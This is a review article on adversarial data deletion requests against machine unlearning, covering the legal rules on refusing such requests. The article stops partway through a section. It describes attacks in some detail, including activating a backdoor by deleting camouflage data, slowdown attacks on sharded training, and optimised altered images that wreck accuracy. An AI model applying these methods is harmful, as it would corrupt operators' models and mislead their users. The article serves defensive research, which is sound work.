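# Adversarial data deletion requests: poisoning through unlearning, slowdown attacks and adaptive requesters

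## Deletion requests, machine unlearning and how they can be abused

A deletion request is a request to the operator of a machine learning model to remove specified data from the training set and the influence of that data from the model. Machine unlearning does the latter by updating the trained model so that it behaves as if the deleted data had never been in the training set. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits the idea to Cao and Yang, who published it in 2015. Much of the interest since then comes from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which give people a right to have their personal data erased.

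The requester is the person, group or program that chooses which data to delete. Most requesters presumably just want that data deleted. But a deletion changes a model that other people use and takes up the operator's computing time, so anyone who can send requests has a little control over both. A hostile requester can use that control to activate behaviour planted in the model earlier, make the model less accurate, increase the computing time the operator needs, or create conditions in which a proven guarantee no longer holds.

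### One request, from arrival to updated model

UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, who may withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email in which UK Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn. Researchers can easily delete those participants' rows from a data file, but they have also trained thousands of classifiers on these records, and deleting a row does not change a classifier already trained on it.

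*Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process for handling a request. Someone whose data was used in training asks the model provider to forget it. The provider chooses an unlearning method based on the type of data (text, images, graphs), the type of model, and whether speed or thoroughness matters more, then runs it to produce a new model. In this process, the provider never checks who is asking, whether the data was in the training set, or how the new model behaves.

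Suppose a hospital has trained a diagnostic model on a set D of 10,000 records, and a patient asks it to delete 12 of them. Those 12 are the forget set, D_u, and the other 9,988 are the retain set, D_r = D \ D_u. If A is the training algorithm, the hospital currently uses the model A(D) and wants one that nobody could tell apart from A(D_r).

Full retraining achieves this by definition, because the hospital discards the old model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set. Researchers judge every other method against it. But retraining is slow, since large training runs can take weeks and requests keep arriving. Subtracting the contribution of the 12 records would be faster, but nobody knows how to do it exactly for neural networks. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give three reasons in *Machine Unlearning*. There is no efficient way to measure how one record changed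 the model's weights. Training draws small batches of records at random. Each update also builds on the ones before it, so a record used early in training affects every later update.

### Exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and certified removal

Training is random, so fully retraining twice on the same data produces two different models. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions of models instead of requiring the unlearned model to equal a particular retrained one. Unlearning is exact when training on D and then deleting the forget set produces the same distribution of models as full retraining on the retain set. Different datasets can also produce identical weights, so nobody can establish from a single model whether a deletion took place. Evidence of a deletion has to come from the procedure, and an outsider has to trust that the operator followed it. The definition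 itself assumes an honest operator.

In approximate unlearning, the operator alters the weights directly, with an update that takes little compute and should produce a model close to, but not necessarily the same as, one from full retraining. Some of these methods come with a proof of how close the result is, while others are supported only by experiments. Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) write in *How secure is forgetting?* that the second kind, called "empirical", is the one widely used in practice, though they give no figures.

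Certified removal is approximate unlearning with a proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined it, and Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, write out both halves of the condition. Let M be the removal method, z the record to delete, and T any set of models one cares to name. Then M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal for the training algorithm A if, for every D, every z in D and every T,

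$$P(M(D, z, A(D)) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(A(D \setminus z) \in T) + \delta$$

and

$$P(A(D \setminus z) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(D, z, A(D)) \in T) + \delta.$$

The probabilities are over the randomness in training and removal. For example, let T be the set of models that would reject a certain loan application, and suppose that full retraining produces such a model 20% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearned model must reject the application with a probability between 18.1% and 22.1%. With ε = 1, the range widens to between 7.4% and 54.4%, which is a weak guarantee. An ε close to 0 therefore gives a strong guarantee, and δ adds a small fixed allowance.

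The condition must hold in both directions. Ginart and colleagues sketched a one-sided version and noticed that, under it, some outcomes that are possible with full retraining could have probability zero after unlearning. Anyone who saw such an outcome would know that the operator had retrained.

Guo and colleagues place certified removal between two extremes. One is to retrain the model for every deletion request. The other is to train with differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single record can shift the distribution of models by much. Deletion then takes almost no work, but accuracy suffers badly. Certified removal makes a fast update, masks the remaining error with less noise, and falls back on full retraining when the error bound grows too large. Bourtoule and colleagues correctly object that the deleted record still has some influence, though masked, and that the method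 suits simple models. Their alternative, exact unlearning, has drawbacks too.

### Sharded training

That alternative is sharded training, which the literature calls SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows.

1. The operator shuffles the training set and splits it into S shards of equal size, with each record in one shard only.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can influence only the model of its own shard.
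3. Within each shard it divides the data into R slices and adds them one at a time: first slice 1, then slices 1 and 2 together, and so on. It saves the model's weights before each new slice comes in.
4. To answer a query it runs all S models and takes a majority vote, or averages their scores.
5. When a deletion request arrives, it finds the shard and slice that hold the record, loads the weights saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there without the record.

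Suppose an operator splits 12,000 records into four shards of 3,000, each with three slices of 1,000, and a user asks to delete a record in the third slice of shard 2. Only model 2 has to change. The operator restores the state saved before its last training stage and repeats that stage on the remaining 2,999 records. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, this takes half the work of training model 2, or an eighth of the work of training all four models. If the record were in the first slice, the operator would have to train model 2 again from the beginning, which is a quarter of the total work. A batch of two requests, for records in shards 2 and 4, means retraining two models, and four requests in four different shards mean retraining all of them.

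*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes the method as exact. Its shards can use any kind of model, but slicing helps only if the model can be trained incrementally, which rules out decision trees, for example, because they have to start over when new data comes in. The speedup depends heavily on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from 250,000 shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from some 600,000 images of house numbers 2.45 times faster, losing less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images for which the right class was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduces that loss considerably.

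The savings also run out. For K random requests in one batch, the expected number of records on which the operator must retrain, out of N, is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K.$$

With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data, 20 requests on about 64%, and 60 requests on about 95%. This is consistent with what Bourtoule and colleagues found, that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards. More shards would raise that limit, but each model would train on less data, and beyond 20 shards accuracy dropped by more than 5 points even on simple tasks. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous requests across several shards among the method's weaknesses. Researchers still build on the method. For example, *Machine Unlearning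 for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove a whole class from an image classifier.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker plants data in the training set to change what the model learns. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides such attacks by their aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy across a wide range of inputs, while targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs, for instance so that a face recognition system misidentifies one person. The attacker needs only a way to get data into the training set, and every user of a service that learns from its users' data has one.

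A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Shafi K.P. and colleagues describe the attack in four steps. First, the attacker adds training samples that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label. Second, the operator trains the model on the mixed data, and it learns both the real task and the link between trigger and label. Third, the operator deploys the model, which classifies ordinary inputs correctly. Fourth, the attacker submits an input with the trigger and gets the chosen label. Tests on clean data don't reveal the backdoor, so researchers report the attack success rate alongside accuracy. This rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the model outputs the attacker's chosen label.

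Deletion requests let an attacker choose when a backdoor starts to work. In the attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker plants poison data together with camouflage data that cancels its effect, so the model behaves well when the operator trains and tests it. Later, the attacker requests deletion of the camouflage data. Once the operator complies, the model corresponds to one trained on clean data plus poison. Better unlearning does not prevent this, because exact unlearning and certified removal are both judged against full retraining on the retain set. Here the retain set contains the poison, so even a perfectly exact method produces the full backdoor.

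### Honest requesters and random deletions

Marchant and colleagues observed in 2022 that the optimistic results on fast unlearning assumed passive users trusted not to harm the system. The best-known experiments support this observation. Ginart and colleagues worked on k-means clustering, which sorts records into k groups around k centres, and timed their two methods on 1,000 successive deletions drawn uniformly at random, as if the requesters had no plan. On about a million records of network traffic, the average time per request fell from about 608 seconds with full retraining to about 1 second with the faster method.

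Bourtoule and colleagues also used uniformly random requests in their main tests, and called them the "worst-case setting". Such requests are harder for the operator than predictable ones, because an operator who knows which users are more likely to ask for deletion can group their records into a few small shards and retrain less. But uniform requests are far from the worst case when the requester knows which shard holds each record. Twenty random requests hit about 13 of 20 shards on average, while twenty chosen ones hit all 20. Even without knowing anything about the shards, a requester can come close to hitting all 20 with 60 random requests, and Marchant and colleagues point out that an attacker can create fake accounts to control more users.

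Ginart and colleagues had in fact raised the problem in 2019, in an appendix. There they separate an ordinary deletion operation, whose guarantee covers records picked independently of the trained model, from a "robust" one. The robust guarantee must also hold when an adversary reads the model and everything the algorithm has stored, and picks records accordingly. Neither of their own methods comes through such an adversary intact:

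- Quantized k-means rounds the centres to a coarse grid, so that deleting one record seldom moves any of them. It retrains from scratch if a centre does move, or if the deleted record was one of the randomly chosen starting centres. An adversary who knows the starting centres can delete one every time and force full retraining at every request. The result is still exact.
- Divide-and-conquer k-means scatters the records at random over many small groups, clusters each group, and merges the results, so that a deletion affects one group and the merge. An adversary who always deletes from the first group makes the group sizes depend on the requests. The resulting models then no longer have the distribution that full retraining would give. The cost stays low, because chance alone fixed the size of the largest group.

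They left the search for methods that are both robust and fast to later work. Sharded training, which also scatters records at random, has a similar weakness. Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, show that its exact guarantee holds against non-adaptive requesters. Adaptive requesters base their next request on models or predictions that the operator published after earlier requests. For these requesters, Gupta and colleagues change the procedure to draw each shard independently of the others. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that existing deletion methods are inadequate even when requests are not adaptive.

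### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

Liu and colleagues sort attackers by whether they contribute data, send deletion requests or only query the model. One user account can hold all three roles, and each added role usually makes the attack stronger. They also sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, the training and unlearning algorithms, and the data. A grey-box attacker knows some of these. A black-box attacker knows none of them but may be able to query the model.

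These labels vary from paper to paper. For Marchant and colleagues, a white-box attacker sees other users' training data and the state of the model but not the random noise that the operator added in training, and a grey-box attacker works with substitute data from a similar source. Attack names are also unreliable. Shafi K.P. and colleagues classify the attack in *Hard to Forget* as a backdoor attack, but it implants no hidden behaviour. It is a slowdown attack, which increases the computation needed for deletion. The attacker plants data that forces full retraining when the attacker has it deleted.

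The table also uses the term "non-member request" for a request to delete data that was never in the training set or that differs from the stored record. The table leaves out attacks that compare models before and after a deletion to learn about the person whose data was deleted, which are a different kind of privacy problem.

| Attack | Controls | Knows | Wants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning, with no deletion | Planted data | Varies | Hidden behaviour or lost accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
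| Planting poison and camouflage data, then deleting the camouflage | Both | Grey-box or black-box | Hidden behaviour | Liu and colleagues |
| Creating a backdoor only by choosing which existing records to delete | Requests | White-box or black-box | Hidden behaviour | Shafi K.P. and colleagues |
| Non-member requests with altered records | Requests | Black-box; some training data helps to aim the errors | Lost accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
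| Planting data whose deletion makes the model worse | Both | Black-box | Lost accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
| Slowdown attack with planted data | Both | White-box or grey-box | Computing cost | Marchant and colleagues |
| Deleting the records on which stored results depend | Requests | White-box | Computing cost | Ginart and colleagues |
| Choosing deletions by the secret random split of the data | Requests | White-box | A broken guarantee | Ginart and colleagues |
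| Adaptive requests | Requests | Published models or predictions | A broken guarantee | Gupta and colleagues |

Marchant and colleagues concede that their white-box setting is perhaps too pessimistic, but they include it to measure the worst case. How realistic the white-box rows are depends on the operator. If an operator publishes its weights and trains on public data, a white-box attacker already has most of what it needs. Keeping both private still leaves the operator exposed to the attacks in every row that works from queries or published predictions.

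## Checking who is asking, and what the law lets an operator refuse or delay

Before deleting anything, an operator has to decide whether the requester is who they claim to be and whether the law requires the deletion. The main rules are the GDPR and, in the United States, California's privacy statutes. Both give the operator some time to check a request, but little freedom to refuse people who want their own data deleted.

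### Erasure under the GDPR

Article 17 gives people the right to have a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) erase data about them "without undue delay". The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when the data is no longer needed for its original purpose, the processing was unlawful, or the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis. One exception covers scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A hospital that trains a model for research might therefore be able to keep a record that a photo app would have to erase.

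Whether an operator who suspects an attack can refuse an erasure request depends partly on the legal ground for the request. If a person objects to the processing, the operator may be able to keep the data by showing compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's rights. Advocate General Laila Medina applied this test, in a non-binding opinion in October 2026, to the case of a man who wanted the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), she left it to the national court to decide whether the Church had such grounds. An operator could try to argue that the security of a model is a compelling ground, though no court appears to have ruled on this. The operator cannot use this argument if the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains.

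Under Article 12(3), the operator has one month from receipt to tell the requester what it has done. It can take two further months where the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell the requester about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepts in its guidelines on access requests that a temporary surge in requests can justify an extension. An operator with a good reason therefore has up to three months to examine a request and perhaps process it together with others, but it can't routinely take that long.

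Article 12(6) of the GDPR lets the operator ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity, but it does not allow the operator to demand a passport from everyone. The GDPR's explanatory recitals mention the ordinary login as a way to identify users with an account. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, the operator may pause the response deadline while it waits for proof of identity, provided that it asked promptly.

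### Refusing a request as abusive

Article 12(5) allows the operator to charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they are repetitive. The operator has to prove that a request meets this standard. The rule applies to requests to erase personal data as well as requests to see it.

In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that an operator may refuse even a person's first access request as excessive if the person made it solely to claim compensation later. According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The company refused, arguing that he was known for doing this to obtain damages.

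The requester's intent therefore counts for more than the number of requests. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* lists the person's conduct and the time between providing the data and asking for it as relevant circumstances. Media reports or blog posts about a pattern of similar requests can also serve as evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU*. But datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* stresses that the grounds for refusal are narrow and hard to meet in practice. A wrong refusal can be expensive because, as E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* explains, the Court also held that a breach of the right of access can in itself give rise to a claim for damages.

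The case concerned only access, but Article 12(5) uses the same words for erasure, so an operator could reasonably argue that the reasoning applies there too. The facts also resemble a poisoning attack, in which someone hands over data in order to make a request about it later. Proof would be much harder to find, though, because Brillen Rottler could point to a public pattern and a demand for money, while an attacker who plants data can wait for months, use several names and ask for nothing except deletion.

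In November 2025, the European Commission had already proposed changing Article 12(5) as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version added a ground for refusing requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than data protection, but only for access requests. Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification* notes that operators would have had to prove abuse only to a "reasonable level". The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that operators could then refuse, delay or charge for requests based on mere claims of abuse.

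The proposed amendments would also make things harder for honest requesters. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied them to four past cases of workplace data abuse. In one, Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's algorithms affected their work. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, they argue that such results would become harder to achieve, since an employer could object that the worker was really gathering evidence for a dispute.

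For deletion services, the more important change came from the member states' governments. Their draft of June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), replaced the Commission's ground with one for requests made with "an abusive intention" and dropped the restriction to access requests, so the ground would cover erasure too. One of its examples is a person who makes excessive numbers of near-identical requests solely to harm the operator. Some slowdown attacks would fit that description rather well, if the operator could prove the intent. A note from the same month, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), warned against a lower burden of proof because it would weaken people's rights and be hard to reconcile with the Court's case law.

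None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 12(5) applies until the governments and the European Parliament agree. The governments announced their final position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that this position keeps the "abusive intention" test, and illustrates the test with an access request. Negotiations can begin only after the Parliament adopts its own position. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted that it had not done so by late November.

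### California's rules and its bulk deletion platform

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to delete personal information that a business collected from them. The business must confirm receipt of a request within 10 business days and respond within 45 calendar days. It can extend the response deadline once, by another 45 days, if it notifies the person. Time spent verifying the person's identity counts toward the deadline.

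The regulations under the Act tie the strictness of the identity check to the harm that a wrong deletion could do. For a user with a password-protected account, the business can rely on the existing login but must ask the user to authenticate again before it deletes anything. For someone without an account, there are two levels:

- For a "reasonable" degree of certainty, the business can match at least two pieces of information against what it already holds. The regulations give browsing history as an example of data for which this may be enough.
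- For a "reasonably high" degree, it can match at least three pieces and obtain a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. Family photographs are the example here.

The business may also ask people to confirm an online deletion request in a separate step. As in Europe, it may charge for or refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that they are.

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets a resident send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. A data broker is a company that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. From 1 August 2026, brokers must fetch requests from the platform at least every 45 days and delete the matching records. The state's privacy agency runs the platform and checks that requesters live in California, so a broker that trains models on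 its records receives large batches of deletion requests from people whose identity it has not checked itself. The Act does not cover data that a company collects directly from its own users, which is where an attacker can most easily plant data.

### Whether erasure reaches the trained model

Deleting a row from a training set is clearly within these laws. Regulators disagree about the model trained on that row.

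The UK Information Commissioner's Office says in its guidance on AI and data protection that an operator that erases someone's training data does not have to erase the models built on it, unless a model itself contains the data or allows people to infer it. Some models contain training data by design. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, compares each new input with stored training records, so deleting a record changes the model directly.

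The European Data Protection Board set out a similar test in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must assess this case by case. The GDPR, including its right to erasure, does not apply to a model that passes. If the developer trained the model on unlawfully processed data, a regulator can order the erasure of part of the dataset or, where that is not possible and the order is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. On that view, the right to erasure covers a system's inputs and outputs but not the model itself.

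In California, by contrast, an amendment to the CCPA that took effect in 2025 states that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The amendment does not specify how a business should remove information from such a system.

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone furthest in practice, by ordering companies to destroy models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had promised to delete the photographs of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. Similar orders followed against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. But these orders punished companies for misusing data, and don't oblige an operator to retrain whenever one person asks for deletion.

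The Council of the EU's draft of the Digital Omnibus would require an operator to erase sensitive data (on health or religion, for example) that it finds left in a model by accident. If erasure is technically impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort, the operator would instead have to prevent the model from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it. The draft gives re-engineering the model as an example of such effort, and re-engineering would presumably include full retraining in many cases. The provision concerns data that the operator discovers itself, so it does not settle what an operator must do when an individual requests deletion.

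An operator that deletes the requested data but leaves the current model alone only postpones an attack through unlearning, because the next model it trains on the reduced dataset will contain any backdoor that the deleted camouflage data was suppressing.

### How often identity checks fail

The best evidence on impostors comes from access requests. *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019) describes an experiment in which James Pavur posed as Casey Knerr, with her consent, and asked about 150 organisations for her data. He used only details about her that an outsider could find or guess. Of the 83 organisations that held data on her, 24% handed it over without properly checking who was asking. Another 16% asked for easily forged proof, which he did not supply, and 39% asked for strong proof. The rest ignored him, wrongly replied that they had no data, or misread the request. About 3% took it for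 a deletion request and told him they had deleted her data.

Mariano Di Martino, Pieter Robyns and colleagues found a similar failure rate in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019). They tried to obtain one another's data from 55 organisations, using publicly available information about the target, and succeeded with 15.

Both experiments took place about a year after the GDPR came into force, and organisations may have improved since. Neither set out to measure deletion, and staff may be more or less careful with deletion requests than with access requests. A wrong deletion is a less obvious breach than handing data to a stranger, and can even look like good service. Still, the deletion rate of roughly 3% in Pavur and Knerr's experiment is worrying, because nobody was trying to have data deleted. An operator can measure its own failure rate similarly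 by having staff send deletion requests in the names of consenting colleagues.

### The record of real attacks

Nobody appears to have documented a real attack using deletion requests to a model's operator, and the attacks described so far come from experiments and mathematical analysis. This is only weak evidence that operators are safe. Few of them are known to update models in response to individual requests, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, since a backdoor does not show up in tests on clean data and a slowdown attack can look like an unusually busy month.

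People abuse other removal channels when they gain from it. In 2023 Google sued two men whom it accused of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false copyright complaints against more than 117,000 web addresses, to remove competitors from its search results. Copyright complaints go through a different kind of system, and the commercial motive was obvious, but the alleged scheme needed little more than what a deletion service also offers, which is many accounts and a form that the recipient has to take seriously.

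### Verified requesters who delete their own planted data

An identity check confirms that the data belongs to the requester. This stops outsiders from deleting other people's records, which matters for attacks that work by choosing which existing training data to delete. The check doesn't help when the attacker supplied the data.

Suppose someone opens an account with a photo service under her real name and uploads 300 labelled pictures, 100 of them poison data and 200 camouflage. Six months later she withdraws her consent for the 200 camouflage pictures and asks the service to erase them. She logs in, confirms her request and, if asked, shows her passport. The pictures are hers, this is her first request, and she wants no money. The operator could not prove any ground for refusing. Deleting the pictures and fully retraining the model would comply with the law, but it would also activate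 the backdoor.

Article 17 of the GDPR does not oblige an attacker to request deletion of all her data at once. California's regulations permit a business to let people choose which data to delete as long as it also offers to delete all of it, so an operator there could presumably offer only complete deletion. The attacker would then have to keep the poison and the camouflage in separate accounts. Strict identity checks make that harder for one person using invented names, but a few friends using their real names could still do it. To catch them, an operator has to examine the data and how removing it changes the model.

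## Checking that the requested data was really in the training set

An identity check confirms who sent a request, but not that the operator trained on the attached data. Many unlearning methods assume that it did. A requester can exploit this assumption with a non-member request, which contains new data or an altered copy of a stored record.

### Why deleting data that was never there can do damage

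Approximate unlearning for neural networks often uses gradient ascent. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on the training records. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the records in a deletion request. If θ stands for the weights, z for the submitted record, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z).$$

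The gradient is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. The formula does not depend on whether z was in the training set, so the operator can take this step for any record in the right format.

The model makes all its predictions with the same weights, so the step affects other records too. For a small step, the loss on another record w changes by about

$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; w) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z).$$

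An honest request usually has a small effect because the model already fits z well, so the gradient at z is small. An attacker can instead submit an altered record with a large gradient that points in a direction harmful to many other records. The alteration need not be visible. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Unlearn and Burn* that small changes to an image's pixels can cause much larger changes in the gradient.

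Full retraining does not have this weakness. If the submitted record z′ is not in the training set D, then D \ {z′} = D, and the operator wastes computing time retraining on the same data. In sharded training, no shard holds the record, so no model needs retraining. The certified removal guarantee covers only records in D, so it does not apply to a non-member request.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the attack works on a simple linear classifier. Each of n training records has a feature vector x of length about 1 and a label y of +1 or −1. Training computes the sum h = Σ yx, and the classifier predicts the sign of h·x. To delete a record, the operator subtracts its yx from h. If the record was really in the training set, this leaves exactly the sum that full retraining without it would produce.

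Before any deletion, the margin y(h·x) is about 1 on every training record, and a positive margin means a correct prediction. The vector h has length about √n. Suppose the attacker shifts each submitted record by a small distance ε, along h if its label is +1 and against h if its label is −1. Each deletion then also subtracts a vector of length ε in the direction of h, which lowers the margin on every remaining record by about ε/√n. After m deletions the margin is roughly

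$$1 - \frac{m\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, each altered record lowers the margins by 0.001. Slightly more than 1,000 altered records make every margin negative, so the classifier misclassifies all the remaining records. The attacker needs to know only h and its own records. The proof assumes far more features than records, which limits how far it applies to real models. In experiments on neural networks, though, ten images were often enough.

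### Over-unlearning with altered copies

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a hosting service that runs a model for its developer. The service has a test set but no training data, partly because users may not want it to store their records. People who want their data forgotten upload it, and the service unlearns whatever it receives. The attacker contributed some of the training data and can see the class probabilities the model returns, but not its weights or architecture.

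They call the resulting damage over-unlearning, meaning that the model becomes less accurate on a class than it would have been if the requester had submitted the original records. In their example, a classifier recognises 90% of dogs, and honest deletion of a tenth of the dog pictures lowers this to 88%. If submitting altered copies of the same pictures lowers it to 80% instead, the extra 8 points are over-unlearning.

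The attacker can alter the pictures in two ways. The first, blending, mixes each picture with one from another class, so that the service also unlearns features of that class. This worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 10 classes, 2,000 airplane pictures blended half and half with cats reduced accuracy on cats by 8.1 points more than honest deletion did. But at a weaker blend, the same number of pictures mixed with birds, horses or ships reduced accuracy on those classes by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. On two harder datasets, blending had no effect.

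The other method, called pushing, makes small, hard-to-see changes to each picture until the model nearly or only just assigns it to a different class. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the classifier was 79.8% accurate before any deletion. Honest deletion of 400 airplane pictures, a tenth of the class, lowered accuracy to 79.3%, while using pushed copies lowered it to about 73.5%. The damage was concentrated on airplanes, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to 81.7% after honest deletion and to about 29.5% after the attack. With 2,000 pushed pictures, airplane accuracy fell to about 2%.

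The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. Hu and colleagues pushed 2,000 airplane pictures towards the class "cat". Of the 878 airplane test pictures that the original model had classified correctly, the model classified 378 as cats after this attack, compared with 5 after honest deletion.

An operator who checks only overall accuracy would probably miss this sort of damage. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, pushed pictures of apples reduced overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points more than honest deletion did. But in a test that pushed 200 apples towards sweet peppers, the model recognised as few as 2 of the 71 test apples it had previously got right, compared with 54 after honest deletion.

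Half of a class is a lot for one user to contribute. The effect also varied with the model. With a different architecture, 400 pushed pictures reduced overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

### Attacks that need only a few images

Huang and colleagues needed far fewer images because their attacker optimises the request against the unlearning method. The attacker starts with some of its own training images, works out how accurate the model would be after unlearning them, and changes the pixels to lower that accuracy. It repeats this up to several thousand times. A white-box attacker can calculate the best direction for each change, while a black-box attacker estimates it by trying small random changes and measuring the loss after each.

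The black-box attack still assumes a fairly powerful attacker, who must know what the loss on the retain set would be after unlearning for each trial request. Requesters have no direct way to find this out if the operator doesn't let them preview deletions.

Huang and colleagues tested requests to delete 10 to 100 images from two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The unlearning methods were plain gradient ascent and two variants that also use the retain set, one to keep accuracy on it high and the other to keep predictions on it close to the original model's.

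After honest requests, the CIFAR-10 model was about 87% to 88% accurate on test images and 98% to 99% accurate on the retain set. The strongest white-box attack reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet. In one ImageNet example, accuracy on the retain set was 96.4% after the model unlearned the original images and 0.04% after it unlearned altered copies that look almost identical. The variants that use the retain set gave no protection, since accuracy on that set still fell by about 89 to 97 points in the worst cases.

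On ImageNet, results varied more when requests were small. With ten images, the white-box attack on plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the retain set by 32 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27. With 100 images, accuracy fell by almost 97 points nearly every time.

The black-box results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret because the two versions of the paper seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues give a test accuracy of 8.5% after the attack in the abstract of the 2025 conference version, but the largest drop in the detailed results of the 2024 preprint is 38 points, which would leave roughly 50%. Either figure would make the classifier useless for most purposes, but the lower one needs confirmation. On ImageNet, the reported test accuracy was 1.3%.

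An attacker can also get by with less knowledge:

- **A different model.** Requests of ten images that the attacker had optimised on its own CIFAR-10 model reduced the target model's accuracy on the retain set by 48 points on average. With 100 images the average was under 4 points.
- **A different unlearning method.** White-box requests designed for one of the three methods still reduced accuracy by more than 90 points when the operator used another.
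- **No training data.** Ten images that started as random pixels reduced accuracy by up to 67 points in the black-box setting. Ten that started as pictures from CIFAR-100 reduced it by up to 31.

Limiting the size of requests would not help much. White-box requests of ten images worked about as well on CIFAR-10 as larger ones, and attacks that relied on a substitute model or black-box estimates generally worked better with fewer images. The attacks also need little computation, since a typical white-box run on CIFAR-10 took little more than a minute on one processor.

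### Exact hashes

An operator can store a cryptographic hash of every training record and reject deletion requests for data whose hash is not on the list. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel value gives a completely different code, so this check blocks both altered copies and invented records.

Hash matching also blocks honest people. As Hu and colleagues point out, a picture converted from PNG to JPEG, or changed in transmission, no longer matches, and wrongly rejecting a legitimate request can lead to fines. People who send a photo from their phone may not know that an app has compressed it. The operator can cause the same problem by computing its hashes after cropping and resizing the pictures, because then even the untouched original will fail to match. It should compute them when a file arrives, before changing anything.

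Hash lists also create a privacy risk. Anyone who has the list and a copy of someone's record can check whether that record was in the training set. For a model trained on one clinic's patients, this would reveal that the person was a patient there. Adding a secret key to the hash keeps outsiders from running this check, but the operator still can.

### Near-duplicate matching

A more tolerant check accepts anything similar enough to a stored record. Huang and colleagues tested four image hashes designed to change little when a picture changes little, and LPIPS, which measures visual similarity with a neural network. They also tested comparing pixels directly, for operators who keep the full training set. The honest requests were JPEG copies of 100 training images, compressed to varying degrees.

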